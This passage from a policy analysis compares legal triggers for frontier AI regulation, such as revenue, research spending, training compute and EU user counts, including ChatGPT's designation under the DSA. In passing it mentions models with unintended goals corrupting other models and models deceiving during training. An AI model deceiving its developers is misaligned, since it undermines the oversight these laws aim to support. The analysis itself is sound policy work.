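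Holding revenue down also costs a developer more than the lost profit, because investors in AI companies pay for growth. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $2 trillion, around 43 times its annualized second-quarter sales. Even at ten times sales, a company that gave up $50 million in revenue to save $10 million in compliance costs could lose $500 million in value.

The F ÷ m limit applies only to revenue a developer actually gives up. It doesn't apply to changing the seller named in a contract, which may cost the developer no profit. The main deterrent to this change is that the company would look smaller to investors.

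### Evidence from other size limits

Economists have good evidence that firms avoid some size limits. In France, a firm with 50 employees has traditionally had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50 employees. More than twice as many manufacturers had 49 employees as had 50. An excess of firms just below a limit is called bunching. The three economists compared the actual distribution of firm sizes with the one a model predicted without the rules, and estimated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

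Some of those firms may have under-reported their workforce instead of limiting it. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu found in 2022 that the bunching was much weaker in payroll records than in French firms' own declarations. If firms did under-report, the rules held back less hiring than the original data suggest, but they also missed some firms they were meant to cover.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US securities law, is a closer parallel. Section 404 made listed companies assess and report on their internal financial controls, but regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders and other affiliates don't hold. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below the limit. He sorted them by their float from before the rule, since companies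 could have manipulated the later figure. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies.

In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) looked for signs that companies were avoiding a regulatory threshold. Compared with control groups, companies that could benefit from staying under $75 million gave up some growth by investing less. They also paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares outsiders held, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings.

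Both bodies of research make it likely that a costly legal threshold will affect how some companies behave and what they report, but their estimates don't apply to frontier AI. A French manufacturer may stay at about 49 employees for years and save money each year by avoiding the duties, while a successful AI developer may be just below $500 million in revenue for only a few weeks. Public float is easier to keep below a threshold than revenue because regulators measure it on a single day, at a share price that bad news can lower. There are also perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, too few for any statistical test to distinguish bunching below $500 million from chance.

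No developer is known to have used any of these routes to stay below SB 53's line, though there has been little time to find out. The $500 million figure entered the bill in September 2025, when developers had already earned most of the revenue that determined their status in 2026. Companies could first plan a full year around the figure in 2026, and that year's revenue won't affect their duties until January 2027. Even then, outsiders may have only leaked figures for private companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, far below the figures in earlier press reports. If outside estimates can be that far off for the industry's best-known company, they are unlikely to show whether a small laboratory earned $490 million or $510 million.

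## Research spending as a trigger, and tests joined by "and" or "or"

A spending test depends on how much a developer spends in a year, so a laboratory with billions from investors can't stay below it merely by having no customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a test in July 2025. Their wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the wording and the figure only as an illustration.

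Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or exceeding typical human reasoning in many fields. A carmaker's self-driving programme would probably fall outside that definition, however large its budget.

Counting planned spending removes much of the delay in SB 53's revenue test. If a laboratory raises $2 billion in March and budgets $1.2 billion for research by December, the rule covers it that same year. But the sample wording doesn't say what counts as a plan. A company could approve a budget of $950 million in January, add $200 million in November, and argue that the rule didn't apply for most of the year.

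### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug company. US law regulates many financial companies as companies, partly because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time. Developing a drug takes years, and a pill already on sale rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. A frontier AI developer, like a bank, has to watch constantly for new attacks on its systems, and a model with unintended goals could corrupt other models if the developer uses it to train them or to monitor security.

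Some of the risks they describe don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded algorithm and use it to build powerful models. An unvetted employee might sabotage systems that safety depends on, or a company might quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. Other risks come from combining models. A highly capable AI agent might lack secret information about biological weapons but work with a weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models might also divide a task that none could do alone, even though each used too little compute to reach a legal threshold.

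These examples bear more on what a law should require than on what should trigger it. SB 53 applies to developers that train a large enough model, yet it protects whistleblowers and makes large developers report on risks from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties would have many of the benefits they want. A spending trigger adds most when a developer has not trained a model above the compute threshold. For example, a company that spends $1.5 billion a year on research might discover a training method so efficient that it never needs 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold would leave the company with no duty to protect that method from theft.

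### Whether a spending figure lasts longer

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending figure to need fewer updates than a compute figure, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. They also think legislators without technical training can understand budgets more easily than compute.

A spending test avoids one of two questions that may become harder under compute laws. If a model keeps learning after release, states with compute laws have to decide whether all the computing used to run it counts as training. If a covered model invents a more efficient design, they have to decide whether the law also covers a smaller model built on that design. States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Under a spending test, the question about smaller models doesn't arise, because coverage depends on the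 developer's total budget. The question about continued learning becomes an accounting problem, because somebody has to divide the cost of running the model between research and customer service.

However, budgets have grown too. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act, introduced a year after the paper, starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or an average of $3.3 billion a year. That is more than three times Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. As budgets grow, a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies that are well behind the frontier. Like SB 1047's cost floor, it will also miss a growing number of capable models as computing gets cheaper.

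Their argument is stronger if large training runs stop being the main source of progress, because the leading developers will probably still have the largest research budgets, however they spend the money.

### What counts as spending

The sample wording doesn't define "spent", and the definition matters a lot for chips. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for chips at the start of 2027, uses them only for research over five years, and spends another $300 million a year on everything else.

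| Year | Chips counted when bought | Cost of chips spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $3.3 billion | $900 million |
| 2028 | $300 million | $900 million |
| 2029 | $300 million | $900 million |

If chips count when the developer buys them, the rule covers the developer in 2027 and, because of the previous year's spending, in 2028. It stops covering the developer in 2029, even though the developer is still training on the same chips. If the developer spreads the cost over several years, as accountants normally do for equipment with other uses, the rule never covers it. A competitor that rented similar chips might pay twice as much, going by Epoch AI's comparison of cloud and amortised prices. It would then spend about $1.5 billion a year, and the rule would cover it throughout.

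AI research staff are hard to count in companies that also do other work. An engineer at a search company might work on both the search engine and a language model in the same day. American companies already estimate how employees divide their time when they claim the federal research tax credit. But a spending trigger would give them a reason to count less time as research, while the credit encourages them to count more.

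Stock-based pay costs a company no cash, but US accounting rules treat it as an expense. A developer that spends $700 million on computing and $200 million on salaries, and gives its researchers stock worth $250 million, has spent $900 million, or $1.15 billion if the stock is counted. If the company is private, the second figure depends on an estimate of what its shares are worth.

A test that counts only spending on compute avoids the problems with staff and stock. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this option, and a Michigan bill, HB 4668, uses it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the bill as covering models that cost more than $5 million in compute, from developers whose models cost more than $100 million in compute over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold is aimed at cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1, though R1 would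 pass it only if the count included its base model. The yearly total is simpler because nobody has to decide which model an experiment belongs to.

### Evasion and smaller developers

One objection is that developers could evade the test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan rely mainly on the doctrines against artificial splitting described earlier. That answer is convincing for a company that splits itself up but keeps control of the parts, but much less so for accounting tricks. A developer could describe $200 million of research as product engineering, or charge more of its chips to customer service, without creating any new company, so doctrines about corporate separateness wouldn't apply. An auditor could challenge the figures, but people can honestly disagree about whether a project has the "foreseeable aim" of general ability. Still, a developer that really cuts its research to stay below the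 line is likely to make slower progress, unlike one that renegotiates a sales contract to lower its revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find a second objection more worrying. Dangerous abilities might spread until models far behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, and a law limited to the largest developers would not cover those models. They reply that such a law would still be necessary, since the most advanced models would pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training.

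They say they have no "very good answer" for everyone else. A separate law could cover the companies just behind the frontier, but only while there are few of them. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily on defences, including ones that use frontier models.

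This shows that a law for big spenders could be useful even though spending doesn't identify every dangerous developer. Even the high estimate of DeepSeek-V3's cost, which includes experiments and staff, was about $44 million, less than 5% of the proposed trigger. A similarly efficient company could develop a dangerous ability a few years after the leaders while spending far less than $1 billion. The size of this gap in coverage depends on how quickly cheap models catch up with expensive ones, which Ball and Ramakrishnan don't estimate.

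### Triggers in company and advocacy blueprints

Anthropic has twice proposed combining revenue and spending. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), published on the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, gave figures as examples the company had discussed internally and asked start-ups for their views. Anthropic made a firmer proposal in its Advanced AI Framework (June 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its own trigger in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

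| Proposal | Model condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Most capable models, with no figure for compute | Revenue of around $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
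| ARI, 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million in the past year on training AI models |

The 2025 proposal included capital spending, so the cost of chips would count in the year a developer bought them. California's July 2025 amendment used the same revenue figure but left out the spending alternative.

The 2026 proposal counts only revenue derived from AI and adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation. A retailer's grocery sales would no longer count, but Google would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, refers instead to "AI-related revenue", which could include much more. The framework's scope provisions don't mention affiliates, so a legislature would have to add a rule like SB 53's to stop a developer from dividing its revenue or research among companies it controls.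 An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests a capability threshold may make sense later.

ARI's proposal counts all of a developer's training spending, which avoids assigning costs to individual models. Since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $192 million at October's H100 price, the $100 million condition would exclude few developers that had trained such a model within the past year. It would mainly exclude those that trained one earlier and have since cut their training spending. A developer that owned its chips might count only half the rental price, about $96 million, and fall just below $100 million if it trained nothing else. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

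OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends basing a federal law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, with yearly audits for "large frontier developers", but sets no threshold of its own. If Congress copied the state definitions, the threshold would be $500 million in revenue. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. She argues that unless the proposal includes a threshold and a rule about who pays, nobody can tell whether it protects start-ups or established companies.

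Google seems to favour a capability trigger. Its white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), includes a section on defining benchmarks for frontier capabilities. Walker's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), gives no threshold in dollars or FLOP. It proposes an industry-backed body under federal oversight for the most advanced models, and existing law for widely used applications. The summary describes the audits as voluntary. If so, the threshold would matter less than in the other proposals, because a developer above it could still decline an audit.

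### How "and" and "or" change a law's coverage

Adding a condition with "and" can only remove developers from a law's coverage, so the law covers fewer harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones. Adding one with "or" has the opposite effect. A rule can also use both words, as Anthropic's 2026 proposal does. If it is written as "compute and (revenue or spending)", it covers only developers that have trained a large model. Without the brackets, a court might read it as covering any company that spends enough on research, whatever it has trained.

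Four hypothetical developers show how much it matters whether tests are joined by "and" or "or". One of them, Birch, is "poor" only in the sense that it has few sales, since a company without money couldn't train a frontier model.

| Developer | Compute for largest model | Cost of that compute | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, rich with a frontier model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $576 million | $5 billion | $4 billion |
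| Birch, poor with a frontier model | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $288 million | $20 million | $600 million |
| Cedar, rich with a small model | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $10 million | $50 billion, almost none from AI | $200 million |
| Elm, popular with an old model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $134 million | $700 million, all from AI | $150 million |

The first three costs use October's H100 price. Elm trained its model in 2023 on slower A100 chips, and the cost given for it assumes $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

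The first rule below is SB 53's test for large developers. The second, a variant mentioned by Ball and Ramakrishnan, covers anyone who has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or at a compute cost of $100 million. The third has the structure of Anthropic's 2026 proposal but keeps the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so that only the structure differs.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
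| Compute "and" revenue above $500 million | Covered | Out | Out | Out |
| Compute "or" training cost of at least $100 million | Covered | Covered | Out | Covered |
| Compute "and" (revenue above $500 million "or" research above $1 billion) | Covered | Out | Out | Out |

Birch has one of the two frontier models, yet two of the three rules don't cover it. The third rule's spending alternative doesn't apply because Birch's research budget is too small. If that budget grew to $1.1 billion, the third rule would cover Birch, but the first still wouldn't. The size of the spending threshold therefore matters as much as whether the tests are joined by "and" or "or". ARI's $100 million spending condition would cover Birch in the year it trained its model, even though ARI joins its conditions with "and". The FRONTIER Act would also class Birch as large if it had the same figures for three years, because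 it would then have $60 million in revenue and $1.8 billion in AI spending.

The second rule covers Elm only because compute used to cost more. The same amount would cost about $58 million on H100s at October's price, so a new competitor could train an identical model and remain exempt. Anthropic's actual threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also cover Elm because of its revenue. The law would then cover Elm's old model but still exempt Birch's, which used five times as much compute.

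None of these tests covers Cedar. To include it, a legislature would have to lower the compute threshold or let revenue trigger the law by itself. A revenue trigger alone would also cover supermarket chains that have never trained a model. If Cedar's small model were specialised in biology and dangerous, a capability test would be a better way to find it.

### Which rule is easiest to avoid

A developer can escape an "and" test by avoiding whichever condition is cheapest to avoid. To escape an "or" test, it has to avoid all of them. Let x be the cost to a developer of getting below the compute threshold, r the cost of getting below the revenue line, s the same for research spending and c for training cost. Each is zero if the developer is already below that line. If each step has to be paid for separately, the cheapest way out costs:

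- compute "and" revenue: the smaller of x and r
- compute "and" (revenue "or" spending): the smaller of x and r + s
- compute "or" training cost: at least the larger of x and c

If a developer faces the same thresholds in each rule, compute "and" revenue is therefore at least as easy to avoid as the other two rules, and compute "or" training cost is at least as hard to avoid as the other two. Birch escapes the first two rules in this list without doing anything, because its r and s are both zero.

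The difference is large for a developer near the revenue threshold. Suppose such a developer has trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, expects revenue of $520 million at a 20% profit margin, and spends $1.3 billion a year on research. If the test is compute "and" revenue, it can avoid regulation by giving up $20 million in sales, which costs it $4 million in profit. It may not have to give up those sales if it can make a cloud company the seller in some of its contracts. If the test adds research spending as an alternative to revenue, the developer also has to cut or reclassify $300 million of research.

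If the test were compute "or" training cost, the developer could not avoid regulation by changing its sales. It would have to keep future training runs below $100 million, which buys only about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP at October's H100 price, roughly half the compute used for its last model.

These comparisons assume honest accounts. Compute and training cost depend on the same records of chip-hours, so a developer that leaves out a teacher model or an earlier stage of training lowers both figures. A test that joins the two with "or" gives little protection against such omissions. Revenue and research spending come from different parts of a company's accounts, so one false entry is less likely to lower both.

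The rule that is hardest to avoid also covers Elm, and would cover more small companies as 10^26 FLOP became affordable. A legislature can reduce the burden on these companies by attaching different duties to different tests, as SB 53 does with its two tiers. Birch would have that law's basic duties but not its heavier ones.

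## User-count tests in platform law and their use for AI services

A user-count test applies when enough people or businesses use a service in a given period. It would cover Elm, the developer with an old but popular model, regardless of its income or past spending on computing, and would probably miss Birch. The most developed examples are two EU laws on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA deals with illegal content and risks to the public on platforms and search engines, while the DMA deals with the power of large technology companies over the businesses that depend on them. Both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier.

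### How the two laws work

The DSA uses a single user-count threshold. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission designates any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU. If the EU's population changes by 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission has to reset the threshold to 10% of the population. By late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), so the threshold stayed at 45 million.

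Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), the Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it is large enough financially and runs a widely used "core platform service". These services include search engines, web browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not generative AI as such.

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 45 million a month in the EU | 45 million end users a month and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
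| Money | None | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last one |
| Period for counting users | Average over six months | Each of the last three financial years |
| How a company can respond | Comment within 10 working days if the Commission relies on data other than the company's published figure | Argue that, exceptionally, the service isn't an important gateway or the company's position isn't entrenched |
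| Designation below the thresholds | No | Yes, after an investigation |
| Start of duties | Four months after notification | Within six months of designation |
| Way out | One uninterrupted year below 45 million | A review, at least every three years |

One of the AI Act's presumptions uses the same figure of 10,000 business users as the DMA. The DMA also requires the company to offer the same service in at least three member states.

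Under the DSA, a company can dispute its user figure or challenge its designation in court, but it can't escape designation by showing that its service is harmless. The DMA's thresholds only create a presumption, which companies have rebutted. In 2023 and 2024 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing were not important gateways, although their user numbers met the thresholds. In 2024 it also designated Apple's iPad operating system, even though it fell short of the thresholds.

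ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to rebut the presumption by arguing that its high market value came mostly from its business in China. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected this in July 2024, reasoning that a high value combined with many European users showed that the company had the means to profit from those users. Money from an unrelated business can therefore count toward a market-value test, as it can toward SB 53's revenue test.

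### Who counts as a user

The DSA counts people who see something on a service, whether or not they are customers. The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) gives the example of a shopper who looks at listings and buys nothing. That shopper counts, with or without an account, and so do the traders and advertisers on the site. The test for search engines is narrower because a user must enter a query and see results. The owners of the websites in those results don't count, as Prighter's *Recital 77* makes clear, although under the DMA, businesses whose websites a search engine indexes count as its business users.

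Both laws aim to count each person once, but neither gives a company a legal basis for tracking people just to count them. Somebody who visits on a phone and a laptop without logging in may therefore count twice. *EU Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, identifies this as a possible cause of over-reporting. Under the DSA, companies may leave out bots if they can identify them without processing more personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement* pointed out that the guidance doesn't explain whether to count visitors who hide their location, or how to decide where a user is. The DMA deals with some of this uncertainty by requiring two figures from services that people can use without logging in, one for logged-in users and one based on something like cookies or internet addresses.

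The DSA guidance isn't entirely clear about the period over which users are counted. Companies have to publish a monthly average over six months, but one answer in the guidance refers to everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months. Suppose a platform has 30 million users each month, and every month 10 million leave for good and 10 million new users replace them. The monthly average is 30 million, but 80 million different people use the platform over six months. The phrase "average monthly active recipients" fits the lower figure better. Still, a loosely worded definition could put this platform far above the threshold instead of well below it.

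### Disputes over the numbers

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from partner sellers, and only the partner business is an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all 83.3 million of its monthly visitors, according to eucrim. Zalando claimed that only about 30 million should be included, based on the value of its partners' sales. In September 2025 the General Court upheld the Commission's count. It reasoned that Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen information from partner sellers, so the Commission could treat them all as having seen it (Euronews, 2025).

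Zalando's method assumes that partners' share of visitors equals their share of sales, 36%. But someone who buys only Zalando's own stock has probably scrolled past partners' products, and the DSA counts people who are exposed to those products, not only those who buy them. The ruling also removes an incentive that could have favored poor record-keeping, since a company that can't separate its users has to count them all. A company that can separate them may still gain by redesigning its site so that fewer people see other sellers' goods. Zalando planned to appeal, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2025).

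Amazon challenged the rule itself, arguing that online marketplaces don't pose the systemic risks covered by the law and that designation infringed rights such as the freedom to run a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, holding that legislators could reasonably expect marketplaces of that size to pose such risks, for example by spreading illegal products. Amazon could still have valid objections to particular duties, but on this reasoning a company can't avoid designation by arguing that its type of service is safer than social media.

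Meta and TikTok objected to how the Commission used user numbers to set fees. Designated companies pay for their own supervision, and those with more users pay a larger share. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for both companies because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions themselves instead of in a delegated act, a more formal type of rule. The court didn't find that the counts were wrong, and it left the fees in place for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the error. Meta had also complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, which follows from tying the cap to income.

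The messaging service Telegram shows how difficult it is to rely on companies' own figures. In February 2024 it reported 41 million EU users, 9% below the threshold of 45 million. That August, when an update was due, it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The European Commission said it was looking into the figures. Telegram's count depends on separating its public channels, which can qualify as an online platform, from private chats, which don't. Telegram was not among the 25 designations the Commission listed in its November 2025 report.

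A user count just below the threshold is weak evidence of manipulation by itself. OpenAI reported 41.3 million users for ChatGPT's search function in early 2025, and its next figure was nearly three times as high. Roblox, a gaming platform, reported 46.6 million users in 2026 and became subject to the stricter rules because of that figure, although a slightly different counting method might have kept it out. With so few services near the threshold, bunching just below it would be as hard to detect as bunching below a revenue threshold.

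### ChatGPT search

OpenAI publishes an EU user count for ChatGPT's search features, but not for the whole service. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the two earliest figures in the table, and GDN Online gives the third. The fourth, from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, was the latest when the Commission designated the service. The most recent comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

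| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, public security, children and users' mental well-being. It must also hire an outside auditor every year and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is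 6% of global annual turnover.

A six-month average lags well behind growth this fast. If the number of users grew smoothly through the first three quarters of 2025, it passed 45 million around late January and reached about 67 million by the end of March, when the published average was still below the threshold. The new duties will therefore start about two years after the service probably reached 45 million monthly users.

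Most of that delay came from deciding what kind of service a chatbot is, rather than from counting users. The Commission designated Shein, which was plainly an online marketplace, two months after the company reported 108 million users. For ChatGPT, eleven months passed between the end of the first six-month period above the threshold and the designation. In late April, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still assessing the service.

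### Separating search from the rest of a chatbot

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, the Commission concluded that ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web to answer a query, and called it a "hybrid service". Other assistants with web search could meet the same definition.

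Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a broader reading in which ChatGPT is partly a platform too, because users can create custom versions of it for others. The number of people using those versions is unknown. They also argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine when it answers from what it learned in training, because those answers meet the same need for information. This argument is weaker because the definition requires a search of websites, and an active user of a search engine must see information that the engine has indexed. A model answering from training searches no websites, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that what it has learned can no longer be traced to particular sources.

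If only web searches count, then OpenAI's figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT solely to write code or talk about their problems. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the search users as only a portion of ChatGPT's EU user base. That portion may be large, since Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If every query had that chance of leading to a search, someone who asked five questions in a month would have a 95% chance of being counted. People differ in what they ask, so the real share of users is lower, but it could easily be well over half.

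The Zalando ruling doesn't settle whether ChatGPT users who don't trigger a web search should count. Zalando lost because it couldn't show which visitors had seen partner products, but OpenAI presumably has a record of when ChatGPT runs a search. The legal tests also differ. A platform's users include people who only see its content, while a search engine's users must submit a query and be shown results from an index. Someone who gets a birthday poem from ChatGPT without a web search has not used a search engine in that sense.

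It is harder to separate ChatGPT's functions when deciding what the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation doesn't appear to divide ChatGPT into parts, whereas the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They think the duties may still cover the chat function, because OpenAI must assess risks from the search service's "related systems". If that argument fails, the duties will leave out long private conversations, where risks to mental well-being seem most likely to arise, even though those risks are part of the reason the law covers ChatGPT. A companion chatbot without web search might not count as a search engine, even if it had 100 million EU users and they became strongly attached to it.

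The distinction also gives developers some control over their numbers, because their software can determine whether a chatbot searches the web. A chatbot with 50 million search users could get below the threshold by searching less often, without losing any users, though its answers would probably become less accurate and up to date. OpenAI is unlikely to manage this, because ChatGPT search would have to lose more than three-quarters of its users and stay below 45 million for a year. Developers may also want the search-engine label because, according to Search Engine Journal, a DMA decision of July 2026 lets chatbots that qualify as search engines get some of Google's search data.

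### Whether the DMA could cover ChatGPT too

Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for OpenAI is no longer far-fetched, now that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI's market value is far above the €75 billion threshold. Its search function also had enough users in 2025. Even if nobody had used it outside the six months to September, the average for the whole year would be about 60 million.

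However, the presumption requires enough users in each of the last three financial years. ChatGPT search launched in October 2024, so its first three qualifying years would be 2025, 2026 and 2027, and the presumption couldn't apply before 2028. The Commission could act earlier through an investigation if it foresaw that OpenAI would soon have an entrenched position.

Counting business users could cause another dispute. A search engine's business users are businesses with websites in its index, and there are certainly more than 10,000 of them in the EU. But ChatGPT gets some of its results from other search providers, so OpenAI could argue that some of those websites are in another company's index. If the Commission classed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, it would instead count developers who had made software for it or connected an application to it, which could give a very different total.

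The DMA bars companies from dividing a service to reduce its user count. A company must count versions with different web addresses or for different countries as one service, but it must count services separately if people use them for different purposes. In 2023 Apple argued that it ran five app stores, one for each type of device, but the Commission treated them as one. An AI company might make a similar argument about a general chatbot, a coding assistant and a search tool that run on the same model, and it would have a better case because people use them for different purposes.

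### User counts in AI rules

California, China and South Korea have put user counts into rules written specifically for AI. Their thresholds are much lower than the EU's, and the duties differ.

| Rule | User count | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 942 | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users | Labels and a detection tool for AI-generated images, video and audio |
| China, December 2025 draft on human-like AI services | 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | A safety assessment and a report to the provincial regulator |
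| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | An average of 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year | Appointment of a local representative by a foreign company |

California's SB 942 covers anyone who creates a generative AI system that has enough users and is publicly accessible in the state. The creator must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered an image, video or recording. It must also put a hidden marker in such content and give users the option of adding a visible label. Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a new violation. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start to 2 August 2026. It also added duties from 2027 for large platforms, using a threshold of 2 million unique monthly users over the preceding 12 months.

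For AI systems, SB 942 is much less precise. It doesn't set a period for calculating the monthly figure or explain how to treat repeat visits. It also doesn't limit the count to Californians, so, read literally, it would cover a system with 1 million users in Brazil and ten in Los Angeles. A developer with several image generators could also argue that each is a separate system, since the law has no rule like the DMA's against artificial divisions. If so, a developer with ten generators of 900,000 users each would have no duties under the law.

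The harm from fake images depends only partly on how many people use the generator. More users will usually make more fakes, and a detection tool is more useful if it recognises more of the images people see. But one person can make a convincing fake with an obscure generator, and millions can then see it on social media. Because the size of the audience depends on the platform, a user count suits the platform duties that begin in 2027 better than it suits the duties on generators. The threshold for generators mainly saves small developers the cost of building a detection tool, and it leaves many smaller systems available to people who want unmarked images.

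China's draft rules covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. They required an assessment when a provider launched such a service, and another if the service passed either of two thresholds, one for registered users and one for monthly active users. The lower threshold, 100,000 monthly active users, is about 0.007% of China's population, which is far too small a share to show that a service affects society as a whole. Requiring another assessment is still a sensible use of a user count, because a provider can't know at launch how long people will talk to its chatbot or how many will become dependent on it. The draft made usage time and users' ages part of the assessment. Companies could avoid the registered-user count by letting people chat without an account, but those people would count as monthly active users.

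A service with many more users will probably have more people who become emotionally dependent on it, but the harm to each person doesn't depend on how many others use it. A small companion service that keeps people talking for six hours a day may be worse for them than a large one that doesn't. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has no minimum number of users and requires every operator to have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide.

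In South Korea, a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a representative if it meets any one of three main tests. One is the user count. The other two are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year and revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million). A company with 1 million daily users meets the AI revenue test if it earns about $7 a year per user. The user count therefore matters mainly for free or nearly free services whose owners are too small to meet the total revenue test.

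A local representative gives the government somebody to contact about the company's safety duties. A count of domestic users suits the duty to appoint one, because more users in Korea mean more people the government may need to protect. The decree identifies dangerous models by training compute instead, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A company could train a model above that threshold for a handful of customers and have far fewer than a million daily users.

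## Counting the users of an AI model under the EU AI Act

The DSA and DMA count the users of a service, but the EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the developers of particular models, and one model can run inside hundreds of services. The Act lets the European Commission consider how many people and businesses use a model when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but it gives no method for counting them.

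### Designation below the compute threshold

Under the current wording of Article 51, the European Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. This route has no minimum compute, but the model must still count as general-purpose, for which the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the systemic-risk threshold, could therefore have the same duties as developers of the largest models.

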